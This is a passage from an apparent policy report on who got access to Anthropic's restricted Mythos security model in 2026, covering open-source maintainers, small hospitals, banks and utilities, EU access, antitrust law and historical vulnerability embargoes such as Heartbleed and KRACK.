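| April | Anthropic | $2.5 million donation | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF |
| April | Anthropic | $1.5 million donation | Apache Software Foundation |
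| May | depthfirst | Up to $5 million in scanning credits | Open-source projects |
| August | Anthropic | $35 million in credits | Organisations that help maintainers |
| October | Anthropic | Free scans | Projects that join OSS Scanner |

Claude for Open Source, Anthropic's free subscription scheme, initially favoured maintainers of popular projects. To qualify, a maintainer needed a project with at least 5,000 stars (users' endorsements) on the code-hosting site GitHub, or a million monthly downloads from npm, the main library of JavaScript packages. *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers* (Willison, 2026) puts the subscription's normal price at $200 a month, so each six-month award was worth $1,200. If Anthropic filled all 10,000 places, the total would be $12 million at list price.

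By November, Anthropic's criteria came closer to measuring how much other software depends on a project. According to Anthropic's *Thank you for everything you ship*, maintainers now qualify if 500 other repositories or 100 other packages depend on their code, if it gets 200,000 downloads a month, or if it scores at least 0.4 on OpenSSF's measure of a project's importance, the criticality score. People who work on well-known projects or contribute often to other people's projects can also qualify. Anyone who doesn't meet the criteria can still apply and explain why others quietly depend on their work.

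This offer also lasts six months. A maintainer who wants a Mythos model with looser filters for security work still has to apply for vetting through the Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's version includes "conditional access" to its Codex Security tool, and Willison (2026), in *Codex for Open Source*, notes that the company gave no exact thresholds.

Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund comes closer to addressing the bottleneck. It supports organisations that patch flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching in ways others can copy, or try to make software resistant to a whole type of attack. Anthropic chose to start with a few large pilot grants, and said in August that it would describe the first recipients within weeks. The funding is entirely in Claude credits and goes to organisations that help maintainers, not to maintainers themselves.

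In June the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and other organisations to coordinate work on security flaws in open-source software. Akrites has a shared team to receive reports, prepare fixes and deal with maintainers, so that several companies do not report the same flaw separately. Its founding members promised engineers as well as money, and Alpha-Omega is providing the first funds. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will maintain it as a last resort.

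The White House launched the other effort, Gold Eagle, in July. It is a clearinghouse where companies can submit information about vulnerabilities, and the administration built it with open-source groups and critical infrastructure companies. At the end of that month, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned that the government had not yet explained how companies could take part, how it would protect confidential reports or how it would set priorities.

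### Does the help reach small projects?

Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation argued in April that Glasswing would make security fairer, because the best tools had been a luxury for organisations with large budgets while maintainers had to manage by themselves. He said that if maintainers could use a strong model for free, they could find and fix flaws faster and return to improving their software. The Linux Foundation was one of Glasswing's launch partners and received part of the money, so Zemlin was not neutral.

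The results so far support part of this argument. Apache's projects got scans that few of them could have afforded, and the high price of a strong model is no longer the main obstacle for a project that Anthropic will scan for free. At curl, free scans found real bugs and one dangerous flaw, but they left the maintainers with more work, whereas Zemlin had hoped maintainers would have more time for their own code.

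Critics also doubt that help given through foundations reaches the many small projects that few people have heard of. Apache scanned its own code, and Stenberg's project belongs to no foundation. Liverton Security reports his complaint that Glasswing's first group left out many projects the internet depends on. OSS Scanner and the broader subscription rules have since opened other routes, but maintainers have to know about them and apply, which the busiest are probably least likely to do.

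Akrites may leave a similar gap. It will take over critical packages that nobody maintains, but many neglected projects have a maintainer who is very busy. Akrites offers these maintainers fewer duplicate reports and some help with patches, but somebody still has to review and release each patch. Rebecca Rumbul of the Rust Foundation, which joined Akrites, said that companies had taken maintainers' goodwill for granted for too long, and welcomed the promise of money and full-time support.

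In May, Lorenc called for a single trusted group to send maintainers checked reports with patches, and Chainguard became a founding member of Akrites a month later. His best guess is that even a well-run effort, working under severe time pressure, could get only about half of the flaws fixed in the original projects, because of how the many small open-source projects work. Chainguard sells secured versions of open-source software, so Lorenc has a commercial reason to expect volunteers to fall short. If his guess is right, companies will have to protect themselves against the other half without waiting for a maintainer's patch.

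## Which other defenders have to wait?

Rural hospitals, community banks and town waterworks mostly run software that other companies wrote. They might have found flaws in it with Mythos Preview, but usually only the supplier could have fixed them. So most of these organisations are waiting more for patches than for access to a model.

### Waiting for a supplier

Large banks employ their own developers. *Community Bank AI Security Readiness Guide* (Dortch, 2026) explains that community banks rely much more on vendors, so they cannot solve the problem by looking only "inside their own walls".

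Suppose 500 small banks use the same system to keep their accounts, and it contains a serious flaw. If the supplier has the model, one team can find the flaw, write a patch and send it to all 500. If the banks have the model instead, each must run its own search, the supplier may receive the same report hundreds of times, and the banks still have to wait for the supplier to write a patch.

A small bank's safety therefore depends on how quickly its suppliers act on problems and tell the bank about them. Dortch recommends asking the main suppliers how they are responding to models like Mythos.

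Hospitals were also waiting in May. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida, who saw no healthcare organisations among the Glasswing partners and wanted AI companies to bring in hospitals and the makers of their software. UNC Health in North Carolina was working with vendors that were preparing updates, and had told its clinical teams that maintenance might come faster than usual.

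At first, Anthropic also required Glasswing partners to sign nondisclosure agreements. It later let them share their findings with other organisations, but until then a hospital may have had no way to learn what its suppliers had found.

### When a patch is late or never comes

Hospitals upgrade patient-record software less often than other organisations might because clinical systems have to keep running. Robert Eardley of University Hospitals in Cleveland expects that updates could become nightly, which would require fully automated testing.

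Small hospitals will find that hardest. They often lack the infrastructure and specialists that larger ones have, according to HealthTech (2026). It cites an American Hospital Association figure that 56% of rural hospitals use some form of predictive AI, compared with 81% of urban ones. The figure does not measure security, but a hospital without the staff to adopt ordinary AI tools would probably struggle to use Mythos too.

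Some old hospital systems will never get a patch. Glynn Stanton of Yale New Haven Health recommends separating parts of the network, so that an intruder cannot move freely between them, and practising how to recover from an attack. Sometimes the supplier can keep supporting an old product. In September 2025 Microsoft offered rural hospitals free extended security updates for Windows 10, according to the hospital association's notice (AHA 2025). These updates help a hospital with old computers more directly than a model that finds new flaws in them does.

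Water utilities had a more basic problem in April because their equipment suppliers did not have the model either. Corman (2026), in *Research-Driven Resilience*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives on 21 May that Glasswing had launched without any vendors of industrial control systems, the equipment that runs pumps and other machinery. He blamed a general bias in cybersecurity towards office technology and the largest companies, rather than Anthropic in particular.

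Even a good search for flaws by a control-system vendor might not protect a utility's pumps. Much of the equipment is decades old, and vendors no longer maintain some of it. Control systems also contain open-source libraries, and there are often no good records of which ones, so a library's maintainers could fix a flaw and the utility might never learn that its pump controller needed the fix.

Corman leads a project that looks for affordable engineering measures to limit the damage from an attack, such as being able to run a plant by hand. The water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, switched to manual operation after an attack in 2023, but some newer systems can't be run manually.

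Anthropic did not name the partners it added in June, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them makes industrial controls.

### Organisations that write their own code

Supplier patches do little for a small firm that sells its own software, a cryptocurrency company whose code holds customers' money, or a state government that built its own benefits system. These organisations have to search their code themselves or pay someone to do it.

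By 12 June Anthropic was offering state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States $15 million in credits. According to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*, smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each, to spend on publicly available models such as Claude Opus 4.8. The programme did not include Mythos. At the maximum award, the credits would cover 150 governments. Anthropic had promised Glasswing's first 50 or so partners an average of about $2 million each.

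Public models can still be very useful to an organisation that has never searched its code thoroughly. Anthropic said one state's security team had used its products to find more than 40 vulnerabilities within hours. The programme also offers weekly training and support from Anthropic's technical staff. For a government that has lost federal cybersecurity funding, this help may matter as much as the credits.

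### How smaller organisations got closer to Mythos

Community bankers worried in the spring that large banks had early access to Mythos and community banks did not. The vice chair of the US Federal Reserve said that "banks of all sizes" were concerned about access, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers.

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gives the Department of Homeland Security 30 days to issue directives and guidance that make it easier for agencies, local authorities and infrastructure operators to get security tools. It names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of such operators, but includes the most capable models only "where appropriate". It also depends on available funding and gives nobody a legal right to access. American Banker's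 headline, *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*, therefore overstates what the order does.

Anthropic began offering more practical help on 21 August, when it let customers on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with Mythos 5. Smaller firms on cheaper plans could not use this service. Anthropic also said it was working with partners to build the model into security products that hospitals and utilities already use. A hospital might then receive a security alert or a suggested patch without being able to prompt Mythos directly. This is probably the most realistic route for an organisation with no security researchers, if it can afford the product.

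Since October, small firms have also been able to apply for Defense Access, the lowest tier of the Cyber Verification Program. If a firm relies on outside testers, Anthropic wants the testers to apply instead. The testers may give clients only finished work that their own staff have reviewed. A firm without security staff could therefore benefit from Mythos by hiring testers who have access to it.

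Independent researchers could not apply for access to Mythos until October. They can now use it to look for flaws under bug bounty programmes and to report flaws they find on their own initiative, but they cannot use it to write exploits. Anthropic reserves that use for approved organisations.

Registering a one-person firm may not solve this. Such a firm could not meet the requirement for two certified testers, so it would need a credential in its own name, such as a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. This favours researchers with a record over newcomers who hope to build one with the model's help.

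### Outside the United States

Glasswing's named partners in April were all American, but in June it expanded to more than 15 countries. CryptoRank, citing a Financial Times report, lists 14 of them: eight in western Europe, plus Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan and South Korea. None of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America, but the list is incomplete, so Anthropic may have included countries from those regions.

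New organisations on the list had to pass security checks before they got access, Business Today (2026) reported on 3 June. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said at the end of May that Britain's banks had not yet arranged access. On 10 June the telecoms company BT became the first British firm to join Glasswing publicly (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*). Others may have joined without announcing it.

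Foreign organisations also had to wait longer after the US export order in June, because the government at first allowed access to Mythos 5 to resume only for a group of more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to Fatimah (2026) in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, has had the best documented wait for Mythos. Reports in early June that it already had access were premature. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank had been demanding access because, as The Next Web reported, Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments rely on, and no European institution could see the findings. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament also called for ENISA to get the model.

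| Date in 2026 | ENISA's access to Mythos |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| 29 May | Anthropic and the European Commission meet in San Francisco; Anthropic then invites the Commission to arrange access for ENISA |
| 1 June | The Commission confirms talks about "possible future access" |
| Early June | An ENISA official says the agency has no active access |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |

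Anthropic was only partly responsible for the delay in ENISA's access to Mythos. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the two sides were also negotiating how much access the company would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. The US export order then complicated the talks. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

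OpenAI gave ENISA access faster than Anthropic did. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA already had GPT-5.6-Cyber when it received Mythos 5. ENISA got GPT-6 Astra about a week after the model's release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A long wait was therefore not inevitable, although the EU may have learned from its months of talks with Anthropic how to handle the next request more quickly. The Commission and ENISA are now drawing up a plan for access to advanced models and expect a secure testing platform to be ready by the end of 2026.

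It is harder to say how much the wait harmed Europeans. ENISA mainly advises and coordinates, and does not maintain the software that banks and hospitals run. Europeans who used products from Glasswing partners could install the resulting patches throughout the summer. But ENISA could not test the model or use it to look for flaws in European systems that no partner was examining.

In other countries, the indirect routes may matter more than membership. On 25 August ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, told local defenders about the planned security products and the Enterprise scans. A Thai hospital could use such a product without joining Glasswing, but only if a supplier sold it in Thailand at a price the hospital could afford.

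### Does selective access widen an old gap?

Small organisations were less secure long before Mythos. The US Environmental Protection Agency found critical vulnerabilities at 55% of 160 water utilities it inspected, according to the water industry association AWWA. More than 97% of American public water systems serve fewer than 10,000 customers, and the Cyber Readiness Institute says many of these have minimal IT or security staff. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the country's 53,000 community water systems (about 420) belong to the industry's main group for sharing threat information.

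Selective access probably widened the gap between large and small organisations for a time. A large bank with Mythos could repair its own code and benefit from other partners' patches, while a small bank got only the patches. Criminals may also turn to smaller organisations if large ones become harder to attack. Still, a small bank that installs its suppliers' patches can be safer than before, even if it falls further behind JPMorganChase.

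No published figures compare break-ins at organisations with and without access to the restricted models. In August AWWA (2026) reported recent cyberattacks on water systems in at least seven US states, but did not link them to AI or to flaws that Mythos might have found. The AI-assisted attacks that the British authorities saw in the autumn used only known weaknesses, so many small organisations would probably gain more from installing existing patches and disconnecting equipment that doesn't need the internet than from access to a restricted model.

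Supporters of selective access argue that releasing the model to everyone would have helped the people who attack the weakest organisations. A criminal gang could start using it the same day, while a waterworks with no security staff might never use it. Corman's main fear for water utilities is that such models will let many more attackers disrupt them. Carefully vetting organisations before giving them access removes only part of the danger, because a small organisation with poor security may also be worse at protecting its account from thieves.

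This is a good argument against an unrestricted release in April, but a much weaker one for leaving out the makers of industrial controls, which could have gone through the same security checks as Glasswing's technology companies. It also does not explain why small organisations had to wait until late August for Anthropic to announce products that would give them Mythos's results without access to the model, an approach Anthropic considers much less risky.

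## Does selective access distort competition?

A company that has to wait for a model may lose customers to a rival that got it first, even if nobody attacks either of them. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had been lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview since the Glasswing announcement two months earlier. Security vendors were especially eager, because they wanted to build such models into their products. Axios wrote that an advantage in cybersecurity used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also came from access to models.

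The lobbying shows how much firms wanted the model, but not whether it helped them take business from anyone. A bank might have wanted it only to repair its own code. Selective access raises four separate concerns about competition. Recipients may gain on rivals in their own markets, and security vendors with access may take customers from those without. The developer may favour its own products or its investors. It may also use safety as an excuse for a commercial decision.

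### Do recipients gain on their rivals?

Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that Glasswing could break antitrust law. In one of Singh's examples, Google could use Mythos to secure its web browser while competitors could not. Once attackers had a similar model, the competitors' browsers would be easier to break into, and Google would benefit.

Selective access could distort competition in some markets, but browsers are a poor example. Mozilla, whose Firefox competes with Google's Chrome, also tested Mythos Preview early and fixed 271 flaws. Several smaller browsers, including Brave and Vivaldi, use the same open-source code as Chrome, so they can adopt many of Google's fixes.

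The risk of distortion is greater where rivals share little code and customers ask about security before they buy. Suppose two firms sell payroll software, and only one has access to the strongest available model. If a large employer asks both whether they have checked their software with that model, only the firm with access can say yes. It may win the contract even if the other firm's software is just as safe.

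Recipients could also have used Mythos to build better products, since it is a general-purpose model. Anthropic limited Glasswing to defensive work, but Singh wanted a regulator to check that partners obeyed this limit. Most of the potential product advantage disappeared after nine weeks, when Anthropic put Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model, on general sale. Partners could also keep what they learned to themselves. Anthropic later relaxed its confidentiality rules, as Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports, but it did not say that partners had to share everything.

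### Did security vendors with access win more business?

Investors initially feared that Mythos would hurt the whole security industry because customers would need fewer traditional security products if AI models could do the work. After Fortune revealed the model's existence in March, shares in seven security companies fell by between 5% and 11% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Shares fell both at CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which became launch partners in April, and at Okta and Zscaler, which were not named as partners.

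Demand for CrowdStrike's products rose. Its revenue for the quarter to 31 July was $1.47 billion, 26% higher than a year earlier. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, said the business had grown "ever since Mythos". He also said that partners in Project QuiltWorks, CrowdStrike's programme for protecting customers against flaws found by AI, were working on possible contracts worth nearly $400 million (Alspach, 2026, *CrowdStrike Is ‘Cybersecurity's Infrastructure Layer’ For AI Era*).

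We cannot tell from this how much access helped. Some of those contracts may never be signed, and fear of Mythos would increase demand for security software whether or not the vendor had the model. Okta, which sells login and identity software, also reported strong demand linked to AI (Willing, 2026, *CrowdStrike, Okta Warn AI Is Turning Cybersecurity Into an Enterprise Imperative*). Early access also did not guarantee success with investors. CrowdStrike's shares fell 7% on 4 June, when its forecasts disappointed investors despite the extra demand (Reuters, 2026, *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors*).

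No vendor appears to have said publicly that it won or lost a contract over access to Mythos. This is weak evidence that no contracts were affected, because a vendor that complained of losing one would be telling customers that its competitors had a better tool. Vendors with access have no such reason to keep quiet. The firewall maker SonicWall, for example, advertises its place in Glasswing and says it contributes lessons from thousands of its partners' networks.

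Membership may also have protected vendors from sudden rule changes. When a US export order cut off newer versions of Mythos in June, Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos kept access to the preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

In Constellation Research's *Cybersecurity vendors ride Mythos-inspired spending wave*, Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, says open-source models can already compete with Mythos. If so, a vendor without access to Mythos could have used one of those instead. But Arora was urging companies to fix old security problems quickly, and his company sells help with that. AISI estimated that open models were still four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks in mid-2026.

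### The developer as gatekeeper and seller

Anthropic decides which security companies can use Mythos, and its own code scanner, Claude Security, competes with some of their products.

When Anthropic moved Claude Security scans to Mythos 5 on 21 August, the model was still only "coming soon" to its partners' products. The Cyber Verification Program did not offer Mythos until 6 October. For more than six weeks, a scanning company outside Glasswing therefore had to compete with a scanner running on Mythos and could only register its interest in using the model.

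Safety explains why products like Claude Security, which show customers only the results, came before direct access, but not why Anthropic's own product came before its partners'. Anthropic may simply have finished first, since it did not have to check another company's controls or negotiate a contract.

Anthropic could also undercut rival scanning companies on price. It charges Claude Security customers its standard rate for the text a scan uses, with no extra fee. Suppose a scan uses $100 of Mythos at that rate. A rival that pays the same rate has to charge more than $100 to cover its staff and software. Anthropic can charge $100 and still make a profit if running the model costs it less than that. Customers get a cheaper scan, but independent scanning companies might struggle to survive, especially if no other developer sold them a model as good.

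The concern about investors is harder to test. Masnick and Gellis (2026) describe Amazon as one of Anthropic's biggest investors. Google is another, and Microsoft and NVIDIA announced plans in November 2025 to invest billions. These companies were four of the eleven outside organisations that Anthropic named at launch, but any reasonable list of companies whose software runs almost everywhere would include them. Investing in Anthropic also did not stop Amazon from later reporting a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards to the US government.

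Singh noticed that Meta and Oracle were missing from the named partners and that nobody had explained the criteria. Anthropic's May update mentioned Oracle's faster patching, which suggests Oracle was among the partners it had not named. This is a good reason to publish the full list, because outsiders cannot check for favouritism without knowing who has access.

### Was safety an excuse?

Axios pointed out that selective access, besides being cautious, let Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from their most dangerous models while both were considering selling shares to the public. Singh recalls that in 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, a much weaker model, because it might be too dangerous, and that the large-scale harm OpenAI warned of never came. Some critics saw the Mythos announcement as marketing too.

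The claim of danger was more than marketing this time. AISI independently tested Mythos Preview and found it could carry out a long attack that no earlier model had finished. OpenAI and Google later restricted their own strongest cyber models, although they could have tried to win Anthropic's customers by selling them openly. They may have restricted them because they shared Anthropic's fears, or because they saw how much attention Glasswing got.

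A company can have both motives, so a more useful test is whether each restriction is wider than the danger requires. Fable 5 does fairly well on this test because Anthropic sold the general abilities to everyone and mainly held back work on a few sensitive subjects. Anthropic also moved Glasswing members into the top access tier without reapproval while asking newcomers to prove that they need it, and a safety reason for this is harder to find. The different treatment would make sense if Anthropic had checked the original members just as strictly, but it has not published enough for anyone to tell.

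### When may a company refuse to sell?

A company can normally choose its customers. In the United States, the main exception is for companies with monopoly power, which courts rarely find in a company with less than half of a market. The European Union puts extra duties on "dominant" companies, and a company with more than half of a market usually counts as dominant. Four judgments show how far these duties go.

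| Case | What the company refused | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Aspen Skiing* (US, 1985) | The owner of three ski mountains ended a joint ticket with the owner of a fourth | Illegal |
| *Trinko* (US, 2004) | Verizon gave rival phone companies poor access to its network | No breach of antitrust law |
| *Bronner* (EU, 1998) | A newspaper group would not deliver a smaller rival's paper | Not an abuse if the rival has other ways to deliver |
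| *Android Auto* (EU, 2025) | Google would not let a car-charging app work with its system for car screens | Can be an abuse even if the app could survive without access |

In *Aspen Skiing*, the larger company ended a profitable arrangement with its rival and refused to sell it lift tickets even at the full retail price, without a convincing business reason. The Supreme Court said in *Trinko* that this case was close to the limit of what the law forbids. The Court worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and leave judges setting prices and terms.

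A security company that Anthropic turned away in April would therefore have had a weak case in the United States. Anthropic had never sold it Mythos, so it had no earlier arrangement to end, and safety was a plausible reason to refuse. The company would also have had to prove that Anthropic had a monopoly, although OpenAI began offering some defenders a rival model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a month later. A hospital would have had an even weaker case, because these rules mostly concern refusals that harm a competitor.

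The legal position has changed a little since October, because Anthropic now sells Mythos to approved applicants. If Anthropic cut off a scanning company that had been paying the normal price, gave no safety reason and continued to sell Claude Security, the case would look much more like *Aspen Skiing*. The scanning company would still have to prove that Anthropic had monopoly power.

Some lower US courts also recognise "essential facilities", which a monopolist must share because rivals cannot reasonably build their own. A typical example is a railway bridge that every line into a city has to use. The Supreme Court has never endorsed the idea, and it would be difficult to apply to Mythos, since a scanning company that cannot build such a model may be able to buy one from OpenAI or Google.

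The European *Bronner* test is about as strict. A company has to show that it cannot do without what it was refused, that the refusal would probably end all competition from it, and that the refusal has no objective justification. The later *Android Auto* ruling relaxes the test when a dominant company built a platform for others to use. Anthropic invites developers to build products on its models, so a rejected vendor could argue that the relaxed test applies. If the argument succeeded, the vendor would not have to prove that it needed Mythos to stay in business.

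Even under *Android Auto*, a dominant company may refuse access that would endanger the security of its platform, and it may need a reasonable time to find a technical solution. Anthropic had a slightly different concern, that users would attack other people's systems. A court would probably accept this justification too, but might ask whether a narrower restriction would have been enough. A complete refusal becomes harder to defend as safeguards improve.

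American officials have at least shown interest in this kind of complaint. In September 2025, Gail Slater, then head of antitrust at the US Department of Justice (DOJ), said that blocking access to "key inputs" for AI was a legitimate subject for inquiry, Jody Godoy of Reuters reported.

### What if companies decide together who gets access?

Agreements between competitors are legally riskier than one company's refusal, because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, applies even if none of the competitors has a monopoly. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

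Singh argues that Glasswing is clearly joint action and could count as an illegal boycott of the companies it leaves out. That seems too strong given what is publicly known. Antitrust law treats a supplier choosing its own customers differently from competitors agreeing to exclude someone. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a boycott can be automatically illegal only if it involves an agreement among direct competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks would be in legal trouble if they had agreed to keep smaller security firms out, but no public evidence suggests that they did.

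Singh's other concern is that rivals in Glasswing share information. Partners could probably exchange details of software flaws safely, because a 2015 law protects the sharing of certain cybersecurity information. The law would not protect partners who used the same meetings to discuss prices or product plans.

An agreement between developers to restrict their models raises a harder problem. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains why they might want one. A Chinese laboratory can use "distillation", training its own model on the answers of a better one. If Anthropic restricts a model and OpenAI openly sells one just as good, the laboratory can copy OpenAI's. The restriction works only if both companies adopt it, but an agreement to do so could look like competitors agreeing to limit supply, which courts may condemn automatically.

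An agreement between developers on access rules could be both better for safety and worse for competition, because customers would have no alternative supplier. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they could ban competitive bidding because low prices would make buildings unsafe. Developers can still copy each other's access rules, as long as each decides independently.

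### What officials and experts said in 2026

The International Center for Law & Economics reported that in April the companies were already sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, but were unsure what the law allowed. That month Omeed Assefi, the DOJ's acting antitrust chief, said he was open to "creative solutions" but would still act against unlawful collaboration (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

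A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress on 23 July would protect companies that work together on certain serious AI risks, including by delaying a release. The companies would have to tell the DOJ before a coordinated delay and prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. An article in Just Security supports the bill, and its writers' institute advised the bill's sponsors.

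The debate became more hostile in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together and for an antitrust exemption that would let them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and feared the combination would protect large companies from new competitors. Another senior US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

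On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. The case relies almost entirely on public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) points out that the suit does not accuse the companies of faking their safety concerns. The suit concerns the pace of development rather than who gets a model first, but developers who publicly coordinated their access rules could face a similar claim.

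By October the Trump administration had called the requested exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked experts whether safety cooperation needed special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One warned that industries had often used safety to justify standards that harmed competition.

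Singh proposes that Anthropic ask the DOJ for a business review letter stating whether the department would challenge a planned collaboration, which would not require a new law. The DOJ issued such letters quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Just Security objects that the letters often take months. That delay is a serious problem for researchers who need to discuss an urgent flaw, but less so for a programme like Glasswing, which ran for six months before applications opened.

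### How good are the replies, and what would show harm?

Defenders of selective access can argue that no single developer has enough power to do lasting damage to competition, because a vendor rejected by Anthropic can apply to OpenAI, which accepted individuals months earlier. This is the best of the replies, but it depends on developers choosing different organisations. Five of the 17 organisations that OpenAI listed in April were also Glasswing launch partners. If every developer starts with the same large companies, having several developers does little to help a small company.

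They can also say that the exclusion was short. Six months is not long for a court case, but security customers often sign contracts for a year or more, so a vendor that lost a customer in May may not be able to win them back until well after the vendor gets the model.

Published rules are the other safeguard. Since October, a small testing firm has been able to see what Anthropic expects of it, and could complain if a similar firm got in with weaker evidence. But Anthropic still decides some applications by judgement. Without figures for who applied, who was refused and how long they waited, nobody can tell whether Anthropic's competitors do worse than other applicants.

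Vendors' sales records would be better evidence than share prices or speeches. Most vendors record which contracts they bid for and why they lost bids. If access won customers, vendors in Glasswing should have started beating similar vendors outside it more often after April, and the gap should have narrowed as the others got Mythos from October. A regulator could ask for these records, along with Anthropic's reasons for rejecting companies that compete with Claude Security.

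## What happened in the past when some were told of software flaws first?

Long before AI companies restricted their models, people who found serious software flaws had to decide whom to tell first. They usually told the maintainer, sometimes also a few large companies, and then everyone else once a fix was ready. The period when only the first group knows is called an embargo. Several embargoes since 2014 have gone wrong in ways that are relevant to who should get a powerful model first.

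### From private report to publication

An embargo begins when someone privately reports a flaw to the maintainer, who checks it and starts on a fix. If other organisations ship the same code, the maintainer or a coordinator privately tells some of them so that they can prepare their own fixed versions. The group agrees on a date, and often an hour, to release the advisory and patches together, and keeps the flaw secret until then.

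The web programming language PHP shows why the maintainer can't fix a flaw alone. The PHP project releases source code, but most servers run a packaged version from a distributor such as Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) explains that a fix has to pass through these distributors before it reaches those servers. If distributors heard about a flaw only on publication day, attackers could read about it while most users had no fix to install.

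Adding a member to the group protects that member's users, but the new member could also leak the secret. No authority enforces the arrangement, and in a small project it may consist of a few emails. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns volunteers that a private advisory on the code-hosting site GitHub has no field for an embargo date, so they have to agree on a timetable with the person who reported the flaw.

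### Deadlines and membership rules

Without a deadline, a vendor could keep a flaw secret for years and never fix it. The best-known limits differ a great deal.

| Who sets the limit | Usual limit | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University | 45 days, with or without a patch | Earlier or later for active attacks, very serious threats or changes to a technical standard |
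| Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days | 90 days | 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw; up to 14 extra days if a patch is nearly ready |
| linux-distros, a private mailing list for makers of Linux and similar systems | 14 days at most, preferably under 7 | None as a rule |

When a vendor patches in time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can update. Under a trial that began in July 2025, it also announces a flaw about a week after reporting it to the vendor, giving the vendor, product, report date and deadline but no technical details. Google wanted companies that build on other people's code to know that a fix was coming, because they often took months to adopt one. But attackers also learn which product to examine.

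The linux-distros list has the most carefully reasoned membership test. A distribution must have users outside its own organisation and at least a year's public record of releasing security fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public. The 10-day rule exists because a distribution that takes months to patch gains nothing from a few days' warning. Someone the community already trusts must vouch for the applicant. A distribution that only repackages another's work normally can't join, because it would have to wait for the original's fix anyway. Members may use what they learn only to protect their users.

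### Heartbleed: a few companies fixed their own systems first

In early 2014 Neel Mehta of Google found a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library. It let anyone retrieve up to 64 kilobytes of a vulnerable server's memory at a time, which might include passwords or the server's secret keys. According to a timeline by Ben Grubb of the *Sydney Morning Herald*, Google had a patch by 21 March but did not tell OpenSSL's developers until 1 April. Cloudflare, Akamai and Facebook also fixed their systems before the public knew.

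Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, then found the same flaw independently. It had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years before two groups discovered it within weeks of each other. OpenSSL's developers decided that waiting had become too dangerous and released the fix on 7 April, the day they learned of the second discovery.

Debian, FreeBSD and a few other projects got a few hours' warning. Amazon Web Services and Yahoo got none. They learned of the flaw from the public announcement, as attackers did, and only then could start repairing their systems. Within about a day, someone had used the flaw to take roughly 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. No published rule explains why Cloudflare knew in advance and Amazon did not, and the most likely reason is personal contacts.

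### KRACK: the project that patched too soon

In July 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, began telling vendors about KRACK, a weakness in the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks. An attacker within radio range could make a device reuse an encryption key and then read some of its traffic.

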